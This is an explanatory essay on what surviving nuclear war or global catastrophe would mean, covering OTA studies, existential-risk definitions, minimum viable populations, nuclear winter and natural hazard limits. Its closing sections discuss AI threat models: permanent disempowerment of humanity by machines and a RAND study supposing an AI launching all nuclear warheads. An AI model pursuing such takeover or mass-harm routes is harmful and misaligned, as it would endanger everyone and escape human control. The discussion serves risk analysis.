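OTA called the attack on missile silos and bases endurable because nations had survived wars and epidemics on that scale. OTA's upper figure for American deaths in that attack was 20 million, the same number of casualties that Gray and Payne thought compatible with recovery, so they roughly agreed that the United States could lose 20 million people and continue. But OTA's figure assumed that the Soviets would spare cities and factories, while Gray and Payne relied on American defences to limit casualties. The executive branch calculated that at least 70 million would die if the Soviets also attacked economic targets and Americans had only the civil defence of the day.

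The same calculations support Bush's factual claim. Even in the worst version of the largest attack, 23 per cent of Americans were still alive after thirty days, well above the 5 per cent that Scheer suggested.

However, the government's analysts counted only deaths within the first thirty days, as air accident investigators do. OTA expected many of the injured to die later for lack of medical care. It thought millions more might starve or freeze the following winter, but could not estimate how many. If the early toll was at the low end, OTA thought tens of millions more could die later, because the damaged economy might be unable to support so many survivors.

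Survivors could at first use up the food, fuel and machinery left from before the war. Before these stocks ran out, they would have to raise production until it at least matched what they consumed and what wore out, a point OTA called viability. OTA described this as a race, and whether the survivors lived would depend on it. If stocks ran out first, each year would be poorer than the last, and "the future of civilization itself in the nations attacked would be in doubt."

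An invented example shows how close the race between restoring production and running out of stock could be. Suppose the survivors need 100 units of goods a year and have 130 units in stock. In the first year they produce 40. If output then grows by 20 units a year, they draw 60, 40 and 20 units from stock, and in the fourth year they produce all they need, with 10 units still in stock. If the same number of people start with the same supplies but output grows by only 15 units a year, they need 135 units from stock in the first three years and run out.

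OTA accordingly put as much weight on how well survivors organised themselves as on how much the bombs had destroyed. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, in a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that a few million people could run a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But the survivors would be disproportionately rural and would lack some key industrial and technical skills. An economy can also lose output worth far more than the destroyed factories if one of them made a part that all the others needed. Kahn's table largely excluded this kind of failure, because it showed recovery taking longer as the death toll rose but always happening eventually.

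OTA agreed with Jones that shelters could save many lives. It accepted that earth stops fallout, but noted that in the dead of winter people would have to dig frozen ground. They would also need food, water, sanitation and medical supplies while they sheltered, and enough supplies and organisation afterwards to stay alive until production resumed. Even with the best sheltering imaginable, OTA expected a strike limited to military bases to kill more than a million people in the attacked country. Jones's claim that "everybody" would survive an all-out war was therefore false even for a much more limited attack.

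OTA did not study a full evacuation of cities, so it didn't test the strongest version of his plan. Some of its other assumptions were optimistic, such as that the war would end after a single attack. A few more weapons could destroy the new centres of population as people rebuilt.

### Schell and the end of the species

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked what nuclear war would do to everyone outside the countries fighting it. He complained that American and Soviet leaders moved loosely between the end of the warring nations, of civilisation, of humankind and of all life on earth. Jimmy Carter, for instance, spoke in his farewell address of "the survivors, if any" living among the ruins of a civilisation. Schell wrote that the annihilation of the warring nations would be a catastrophe beyond anything in history, "but it would not be ..." He thought the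 differences mattered because each outcome would call for a different political response.

Some of the statements he collected were more precise than others. A 1981 Soviet government booklet said nuclear war would "most probably" mean the end of civilisation and "may" destroy all mankind, which gives the two outcomes different likelihoods, though without numbers.

Schell's own case rested on the possibility of extinction. He worried especially about damage to the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and he argued that scientists understood the earth too poorly to say whether a full-scale war would kill everyone. Despite this uncertainty, he thought people should treat nuclear war as if they knew it would end the species, because extinction would be a loss without limit and they had no right to gamble on it.

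If any chance of extinction is intolerable, it hardly matters whether a war would probably kill 20 million Americans or 160 million, which is the kind of question Kahn and OTA studied. The argument also goes too far, because it would have required people to treat the Brookhaven collider as certain to destroy the Earth. Schell could fairly answer that physicists had put a very low upper limit on the collider's risk, and that nobody had done so for a nuclear war.

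Kahn's reply appeared in a book published after he died in 1983. In the extract *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), he quotes Schell's appeal for all nations to give up violence and love one another, and dismisses it as a matter for churches rather than governments. He answers the extinction argument separately, without naming Schell. He writes that no "respectable objective analyses" showed that nuclear war was likely to destroy all human life, though the data and theory were so poor that "one cannot be absolutely certain". He allows that a war might deplete the ozone layer or, less probably, start an ice age, but sees no suggestion that either would wipe out humanity.

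Kahn and Schell appear to have been closer in their views than their tone implies. Kahn said extinction was unlikely and Schell said nobody could exclude it, and both statements can be true. Neither gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how far apart they were. They openly disagreed about how a government should respond to a chance of extinction it could not measure. Schell thought this chance overrode everything else, while Kahn thought it offered no useful guidance for policy. Both wrote before late 1983, when scientists published the first calculations of nuclear winter and gave the worry about the rest of the world a new basis.

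### What more evidence could have settled

Several of these disputes were about facts. Gray and Payne's argument, like Jones's, depended on defences and shelters working far better than OTA thought anyone could count on. Engineers could have tested some of this, such as how often an interceptor hits a missile or how much fallout a covered trench keeps out, but other parts, such as whether people would leave the cities in time, depended on the crisis itself.

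Kahn's later argument depended on whether preparing for nuclear war would make it more likely, a question he passed over quickly. He proposed that defences at home and attacks on Soviet forces might cut the deaths in a war from between 50 and 100 million to between 10 and 40 million. That reduction would be well worth having whether or not anyone called the result survivable, and he thought it immoral for a nation not to take at least the simple and inexpensive steps towards it. His critics feared that such measures would make leaders bolder in a crisis, or frighten the Soviets into striking first. Using the upper figures of 100 million and 40 million, the measures would raise the expected number of deaths if they made war more than two and a half times as likely. Kahn thought they would make little difference to the likelihood of war, but he gives no estimate of it in the extract.

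Other disagreements would have remained whatever the evidence. Suppose all the participants had accepted one forecast: 60 million Americans die, the president and the missile commanders live, a third of industry still runs, the Soviet Union fares worse, and the rest of the world is largely unharmed. This outcome would arguably meet Bush's conditions for a winner. Whether it would meet Gray and Payne's is doubtful, because the toll is three times the one they were aiming for, though still below the level they thought would make a threat not credible. Jones's prediction would have failed. By Schell's account, the world would not have ended. Beres would still ask what good the war had done anyone.

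The forecast does not answer OTA's question of whether the country would ever produce enough to support the survivors. The government had not worked that out either. An appendix to OTA's study, also on Atomic Archive, reviewed years of official analyses that counted deaths and destroyed targets. According to the appendix, national survival and recovery would be a more meaningful measure, but the issues involved had "not even been properly formulated for analysis."

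## Does humanity survive if some people live but civilisation never recovers?

OTA's analysts could count the dead but had no agreed way to tell whether a nation had survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, faced the same difficulty for humanity as a whole. He sorted risks on a grid by scope and intensity, his word at the time for severity. Most of the examples in this version of the grid are his, but the broken leg and the flood are not.

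| Who is in danger | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A broken leg | Death, or life in prison |
| A region or a people | A flood after which a town rebuilds | Genocide that annihilates a people |
| All of humanity | A deep global recession | Existential risk |

A disaster is endurable if its victims can recover from the damage or cope with it. It is terminal if it kills them all or does permanent damage that takes away most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to.

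"Endurable" is the nearest scholarly word to "survivable", but it is stricter. Bostrom classes a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement as terminal rather than endurable, even though the victim is still alive. His test depends on the kind of life left to survivors, as does Kahn's question about whether they would envy the dead.

Bostrom warned that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor. Humanity could eventually recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, but either would be horrible and could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. Similarly, the hypothetical disaster that kills 90 per cent of people would be endurable for humanity if the survivors rebuilt, even though it would be terminal for 7.2 billion people.

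The bottom right-hand cell holds the risks that Bostrom called existential, which threaten either to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By the second criterion, a disaster can be existential even if people live through it.

### What Bostrom changed in 2013

Ageing kills everyone alive, so it looks both global and terminal on Bostrom's first grid, even though humanity carries on. Torres (2015) writes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that this case prompted Bostrom to add later generations to the grid.

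*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that has to affect all or almost all future generations. It also replaces "terminal" with "crushing", which means causing death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An endurable harm is now one that is significant but doesn't completely ruin quality of life.

He then listed four ways humanity's future could fail. He defined each in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable.

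- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved, for instance because machines without consciousness have replaced people.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

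Bostrom counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as a form of permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, however many people survive. But he thought that anyone predicting such a collapse has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild. The disaster might have destroyed some resource they need, or irreversibly damaged the human gene pool. Or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilisation, and that knowledge could not be erased. Estimating the chance of recovery requires evidence about survivors and supplies as well as a definition of existential catastrophe.

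### A regime that people might escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested three definitions of existential catastrophe on two stories. The simplest definition is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In the first story, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and watches everyone so closely that nobody can ever rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone starves.

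On the simple definition, only the eruption is an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover did most of the damage, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Bostrom's definition fits their view, since it counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe for permanently destroying humanity's potential.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. He describes it as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which may be a world without humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation that is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

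In the second story, people have a slight chance of escaping the regime. It is unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to deny that it is one, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first story. But if they escape, the loss was not permanent, and it is odd to call it existential.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed a third definition, under which an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. "Value" means whatever people care about, and "expected" means averaged over all the ways the future might go.

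Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth 1, and people have a 10 per cent chance of escaping. After the takeover, the future's expected value is 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1, or 10.9 units, so the takeover has destroyed 89 per cent of the original 100. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the expected value drops from 10.9 units to 1, a loss of 91 per cent of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the value rises back to 100, which they call an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

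Humanity can recover completely from an existential catastrophe on this definition, but not on Bostrom's, because he requires the loss to be permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't say how large a "large fraction" is. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would both be reasonable. At 90 per cent, the takeover in the example just misses the threshold, and would count as existential only if the chance of escape were below about 9 per cent. At 50 per cent, it counts unless people have roughly an even chance of escaping.

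### Judging by what happens or by what to expect

Suppose the 800 million survivors of the invented disaster have a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding civilisation but, by bad luck, never do. Anyone who judges the disaster by its actual results will call it an existential catastrophe. Someone who judges it by the results expected at the time won't, because it removed only about 5 per cent of the future's expected value. (This uses the same scale as before, with a future without civilisation worth 1 unit, and ignores the value of the lives lost.) On the second view, the existential catastrophe came later, when something ended the survivors' good prospects.

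Greaves calls these approaches *ex post* and *ex ante*. In her example, a global dictatorship has about a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out, but people overthrow it. The takeover was therefore an existential catastrophe *ex ante* but not *ex post*.

Judging an event by its results is simple, but nobody can be sure of the verdict when the event happens. This approach can also count a small act as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across a road slightly changes who meets whom and which people are born, and that this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds it odd but not absurd to call the help an existential catastrophe, because it doesn't follow that anyone should spend a fortune on preventing people from crossing roads.

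Judging by expectations requires choosing which probabilities to use. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship rules the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has already made the regime permanent. If other people discover this, their estimate of humanity's prospects collapses. Greaves's intuition is that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She would therefore use the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but count only the change that an event would itself cause. The discovery does not count because it does not cause the lock-in.

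She also doubts that "potential" adds anything to expected value, because the two are the same on the reading she thinks works. If humanity's potential is instead the best future still possible, then even a 1 per cent chance of escape leaves it untouched, and the dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe. If potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible, the definition leaves out many of the cases people fear, since a lasting dictatorship is dangerous because people may not act wisely.

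Greaves would keep one part of Bostrom's definition, the requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and life returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as great as that from extinction. But humanity would have survived by any ordinary standard, and the realistic cases that worry researchers are not like this. Her preferred definition therefore covers only events that permanently remove a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against the loss from immediate and painless extinction.

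Under all these definitions, a future either counts as survival or does not, yet two futures that both count may differ enormously. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people who care about the long term should not aim only to prevent existential catastrophe. They think people can also change the long-term future substantially in other ways, such as by influencing which values and institutions become locked in.

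### Whose idea of a good future?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to any definition based on lost value, because somebody has to decide what is valuable. They argue that the field has relied on three beliefs, which together they call techno-utopian. The first is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The second is the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human, and the third is that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. Cremer and Kemp think few people today hold all three.

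Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 list, this counts as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war does. Bostrom's partial defence is that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and that he specified stagnation without any judgement of value. But he also says that his four classes are of comparable seriousness, and hardly anyone who hears "catastrophe" will think of a world like this one.

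Ord's definition leaves "potential" open because he wants humanity to reach safety first and then take its time working out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of it. They say Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may not find a future without industry abhorrent. Torres mentions anarcho-primitivists, who might say that life will reach its full potential only when people go back to hunting and gathering. An anarcho-primitivist could say that humanity had survived and was better off in a world where civilisation never recovered.

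Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how extinction and global catastrophes might happen from the ethics of what would be lost. A researcher could then estimate the chance that everyone dies without deciding which futures are worth having.

The main argument against using extinction alone is that it leaves out outcomes that many people would think about as bad. Greaves lists three:

- War or disease leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
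- A totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most future people live very badly.
- Climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

She adds that some people doubt that extinction would be bad, for instance because they care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. Many of them would still consider a permanent dictatorship a disaster.

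Greaves's argument is strong for the dictatorship, which almost nobody would want, but weaker for the other two outcomes, because people may disagree about how much a smaller or simpler society has lost. Cremer and Kemp accept part of the argument, since they suggest that researchers start by specifying the dystopias that most theories of value would reject. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether such outcomes should share a name with extinction. Separate names seem better in a public claim about survival, because a speaker can then give separate chances for extinction and permanent dictatorship, and listeners can decide how bad each would be.

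Even "extinction" requires a judgement about who counts as human. Torres describes a distant future in which people have evolved into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but no disaster has happened. In another of Torres's cases, superintelligent minds copied from the brain of a religious extremist kill every human being, then colonise space and live happily. This may not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential. It would still be perverse to describe such an event as survivable to anyone alive today.

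### Three separate endings

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) nearly provides the separate names that Cremer and Kemp's advice calls for. The paper is about AI, but the three outcomes it distinguishes could have other causes. The first is the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people may remain alive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way of regaining it.

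Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential outcome is. The invented disaster kills 90 per cent of people, but if the survivors rebuild and keep control of their future, none of the three endings has occurred. A gradual and permanent handover of power to machines could bring about the third ending without killing anyone, because people could be numerous, healthy and rich and still be permanently disempowered.

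The endings also need separate probabilities. Suppose that, given some hazard, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. The chance of avoiding all three depends on how the endings are related. It is about 50 per cent if they are independent, but they may well share causes. It is 40 per cent if no two of them can happen together, and 70 per cent if extinction and collapse happen only in cases where people are also disempowered. Someone who says that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving could be right about extinction even if there is a 60 per cent chance of one of the three endings.

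Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. If the survivors still have no power grid after two centuries, an observer can report that fact. But to call the collapse irreversible, she also needs a reason why rebuilding will remain impossible. Bostrom also asked for such a reason.

Their scheme still requires value judgements. They set no numerical threshold for collapse, and an assessor would have to choose which functions of society matter and how much recovery is enough. They also acknowledge that people may disagree about which kinds of influence are meaningful. But a critic can dispute one of those choices without settling what the whole future is worth.

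The table applies the three definitions to six outcomes. "Yes" means that humanity survives, in the sense that the outcome is not an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Loss of potential | Loss of expected value, judged at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces humanity | No | No | No |
| 90 per cent die and the survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless rebuilding had looked unlikely |
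| 90 per cent die and civilisation never recovers | Yes | No | No, unless rebuilding had looked likely |
| People escape an oppressive regime against the odds | Yes | Unclear | No, despite the later recovery |
| People live well for a billion years without new technology | Yes | No for Bostrom | Depends on what one values |
| People live in comfort but permanently lose control | Yes | No, if control is essential to humanity's potential | Depends on what one values |

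People who report risk estimates often confuse the first two definitions. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly present Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction. Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, in which people would still be alive, so the chance he gives to extinction can be no higher than one in six.

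## How many survivors would humanity need, and which disasters would leave them?

Humanity avoids extinction only if some people are alive when a disaster ends and their descendants don't die out. Conservation biologists have spent decades estimating how many animals a species needs to persist, and many of the figures people quote for humanity are based on their methods.

### The smallest population that lasts

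A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals that has a given chance of surviving for a given time. The usual standard is at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving at least 100 years. Traill, Brook and colleagues (2010) call this an arbitrary convention in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*. Bad luck can wipe out a small population, for example if one generation is nearly all male or a hard winter kills everyone. Close relatives also end up mating, which makes their offspring less healthy, and the population loses genetic variety that would help it adapt.

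Biologists can sometimes observe which populations survive. Over 50 years, isolated populations of fewer than 50 bighorn sheep died out, while those of 100 or more generally persisted. More often, biologists use a computer model to simulate a population through years of random births, deaths, weather and catastrophes. They run the model many times with different starting sizes to find the smallest population that lasts a century in at least 90 per cent of runs.

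Published figures range from 20 individuals to 100,000. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw) gives a median minimum viable population of 1,377 individuals across 1,198 species. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook) gives a median of 4,169 across 212 species.

Some of that spread comes from the chosen standard for survival rather than from differences between species. According to Traill and colleagues, requiring a 90 per cent chance of survival instead of 50 per cent can raise the median by up to 10,000 individuals, and planning for 1,000 years instead of 10 raises it by many thousands. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* adds that minor changes to a model tend to shift the minimum population more than its other results. So a claim that humanity needs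 5,000 people means little unless it gives the probability of survival and the period covered.

A second method considers only genetics and uses the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. A population with an effective size of n loses a fraction 1/(2n) of its diversity each generation, so the loss is 1 per cent at an effective size of 50 and 0.1 per cent at 500. One well-known estimate is that new mutations make up for the loss at an effective size of about 500. Real populations have on average about ten times as many adults as their effective size, partly because some individuals have many offspring and others have none, so this estimate implies roughly 5,000 adults. Other geneticists put the necessary effective size at 5,000, which implies roughly 50,000 adults.

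### Figures for people

The most careful estimate for humans comes from archaeology. *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many people must have reached Sahul, the landmass that once joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea, between 65,000 and 50,000 years ago. The simulation used death rates from modern hunter-gatherers and an average of 4.69 births per woman, and ran for 100 generations, or nearly 2,800 years. With 1,300 to 1,550 founders, the population had about a 10 per cent chance of falling below 50, the threshold for counting it as lost. The founders could also have arrived in groups of about 130, roughly every 70 years for seven centuries.

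At the model's underlying growth rate of 0.37 per cent a year, a population of 1,300 would grow to only about 8,000 in five centuries, even if no disasters struck.

*Living on the edge*, a study of why the Neanderthals disappeared, treats a population as extinct once it has fewer than 5,000 members, a threshold taken from ecology. By that rule, 1,300 founders of Sahul would have counted as extinct when they arrived.

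Falling below a minimum doesn't guarantee extinction either. Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis of civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly all the same. (Those 350 people lived among the far larger population of medieval Europe, which the last people on Earth could not do.)

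Whether a particular group of survivors would last depends on who they are and where they live, as well as how many there are. Fifteen hundred people of all ages in one valley would have a reasonable chance, but if the same number were split into groups of ten on different continents, the groups might never meet. If most of the survivors were over fifty, they would have few children. Bradshaw and colleagues assumed equal numbers of men and women who already knew how to live by hunting and gathering. Their result was most sensitive to death rates and fertility, both of which would probably be much worse among people who had always bought their food in shops.

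### The claim that 1,280 ancestors survived

A genetic study appeared to show that our ancestors had once survived in very small numbers. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors' population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that small for about 117,000 years, or nearly 5,000 generations.

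The figure of 1,280 counts only the people who bred. At the usual ratio of ten people to each breeder, the total population would have been nearly 13,000.

Most specialists doubt that the bottleneck happened. Lawler (2023), reporting for the news agency AFP, quoted one scientist as saying population geneticists were "pretty much unanimous" that the claim was unconvincing, though none denied that human ancestors might have come close to extinction at some point. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* notes that fossils from many parts of the world date from that period, so any crash may have been local.

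The statistical objection is more damaging. Hu and colleagues' program, FitCoal, searches for a population history that would produce the observed tally of how many people carry each genetic variant. But very different histories can produce almost the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history that had only a mild decline but produced nearly the same tally as the severe bottleneck. When they tested three programs on data simulated from the mild history, two recovered roughly the right answer, while FitCoal wrongly inferred a sharp bottleneck.

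They also noticed that Hu and colleagues found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago, so both should carry traces of a bottleneck 900,000 years ago. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better.

Some early crash remains possible. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) infer that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago, which merged again about 300,000 years ago. The population that supplied roughly 80 per cent of our ancestry went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, but the other existed at the same time, with an effective size of about 39,000.

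Even a real bottleneck would be weak evidence about a future disaster. Those ancestors knew how to feed themselves where they lived, and survivors of a future disaster might not. Also, any population that shrank to 1,280 and then died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so this method detects only the bottlenecks that populations survived.

### What might follow a collapse

Rodriguez assumes that a disaster has killed a given share of people and that food, water, power and government have failed worldwide. She then asks whether extinction would follow fairly directly, within about a generation. Her second case starts with 800 million survivors, the same number as in the hypothetical disaster used throughout this discussion.

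| Killed at first | Left alive at first | Other damage | Her best guess at who lives on | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Tens of millions or more | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

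She is optimistic about the species for three main reasons. Survivors could live for a year or more on stocks of food and other goods while they learned to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. And survivors would be scattered, so a drought or an outbreak that destroyed one group would leave others untouched.

She is far less optimistic about individuals' chances of survival. If 8 million of the 800 million survived the famine and fighting, which is well within her range, the share killed would rise from 90 to 99.9 per cent.

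Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. But she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the climate is undamaged, because groups that small might fail to grow food or might be wiped out by a series of natural shocks.

To test her conclusions, she calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If each of n groups has a chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is p to the power of n. If 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance of dying out is 99 per cent, the chance of extinction rises to about 45 per cent. If the same people instead live in eight groups of 100,000, each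 with an 80 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is just under 17 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If the 80 groups also face a 5 per cent chance of a shock that kills them all, such as a second collapse of the climate, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, 250 times the first figure. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations would be too optimistic if the groups' fates were correlated.

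All of this rests on little research. The 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces her as possibly the person who has spent the most time on the question. The hours she reports for the parts of this analysis total between 13 and 23, and she calls it a first step.

Several objections concern what survivors would lack. Petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten, and earlier generations have already taken much of the coal and oil reachable with simple tools. This is a serious obstacle to rebuilding industry, a question Rodriguez leaves aside, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people farmed for thousands of years without coal or oil. One commenter thought she was too gloomy about the mildest case, because the surviving half of the population could run the best half of the farmland and oil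 wells, and each person might have more food and fuel than before. Another replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, and that modern crops might do badly without fertiliser and pesticides.

Survivors could die sooner from a loss of knowledge. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they didn't know the local Inuit's hunting techniques. But she argues that future survivors would have libraries, knives and matches, and she found nearly all the information such explorers had needed in one popular survival handbook. Catching a seal takes more than reading about it, though, and her biggest uncertainty in the mildest case is how hard it would be to survive on basic knowledge.

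The objection that most limits her conclusion is that she largely sets aside later disasters. She expects fighting to subside once there is enough food for the survivors. Commenters answered that groups also fight for revenge or power, or because each fears the other will strike first. One argued that survivors might regain access to weapons of mass destruction before they rebuilt the treaties and governments that restrain their use. That commenter also suggested that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a total one, since more of the weapons would still work.

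### Nuclear winter

The American study of 1979 did not consider the smoke from burning cities, which could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from any explosion. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, gives the best-known estimates of the resulting famine, made by Xia and colleagues in 2022. They calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion.

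If the second figure is right, just under 3 billion people would survive, which is far from extinction. But over 60 per cent of humanity would die, including many people in countries that took no part.

Scientists disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce and how far it would spread. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that a nuclear exchange would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. The death toll therefore depends on how cities burn as well as on how many weapons explode. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

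The places most likely to keep farming are in the southern hemisphere. Rodriguez cites models of a Russian–American war in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the north and 5 to 10 °C in the south. She expects agriculture to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. Distance would also protect these places from fallout, which by her rough estimate would be lethal across at most 7.5 per cent of the north's land.

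A refuge has to feed migrants as well as residents, and one commenter warned that migrants could overwhelm Australia and New Zealand. The commenter added that some crops could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers mostly plant them far away, so someone would have to ship the seed there. Refuges also weaken the argument from scattered survivors. Rodriguez accepts that if nearly everyone left alive is in one corner of Australia, a single drought or further attack could wipe out the species.

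### The long record of natural hazards

Researchers can put an upper limit on the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards without studying any of them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall argued in 2019 that if nature often wiped out species like ours, our lineage would probably not have lasted this long. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived, they put the annual chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000.

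*Homo* has existed for about two million years. If its annual risk of extinction had stayed roughly constant at 1 in 870,000, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 10 per cent. A higher risk would make its survival less likely, so this rate serves as an upper limit, equivalent to about 1 in 8,700 per century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 200,000 years, so the same calculation for our species alone gives a limit ten times higher, at 1 in 87,000 a year.

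A drawback of using the whole genus is that *Homo* survived even though the Neanderthals, who belonged to it, did not. The bottleneck claim's problem also applies, since only members of a surviving lineage can look back at its record. Other evidence helps. Astronomers have tracked 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. Flood basalts, the vast lava flows linked to three mass extinctions, begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

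Baum objected in 2023 that the limit does not account for how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption that early humans could have survived might now disrupt the food supply of billions. The objection is strongest for the number of deaths, which the limit does not cover. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population. A natural hazard can therefore be as severe as the hypothetical disaster across two continents without threatening the species.

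The record of two million years of survival is no guide to dangers that people have only recently learned to create. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, nearly 300 times the limit for natural risks. Others who have studied biological weapons think they are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but they can't use the survival record to support that view.

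### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a small team that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis, set out in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could do so using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

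The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive and could potentially rebuild the species. The warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

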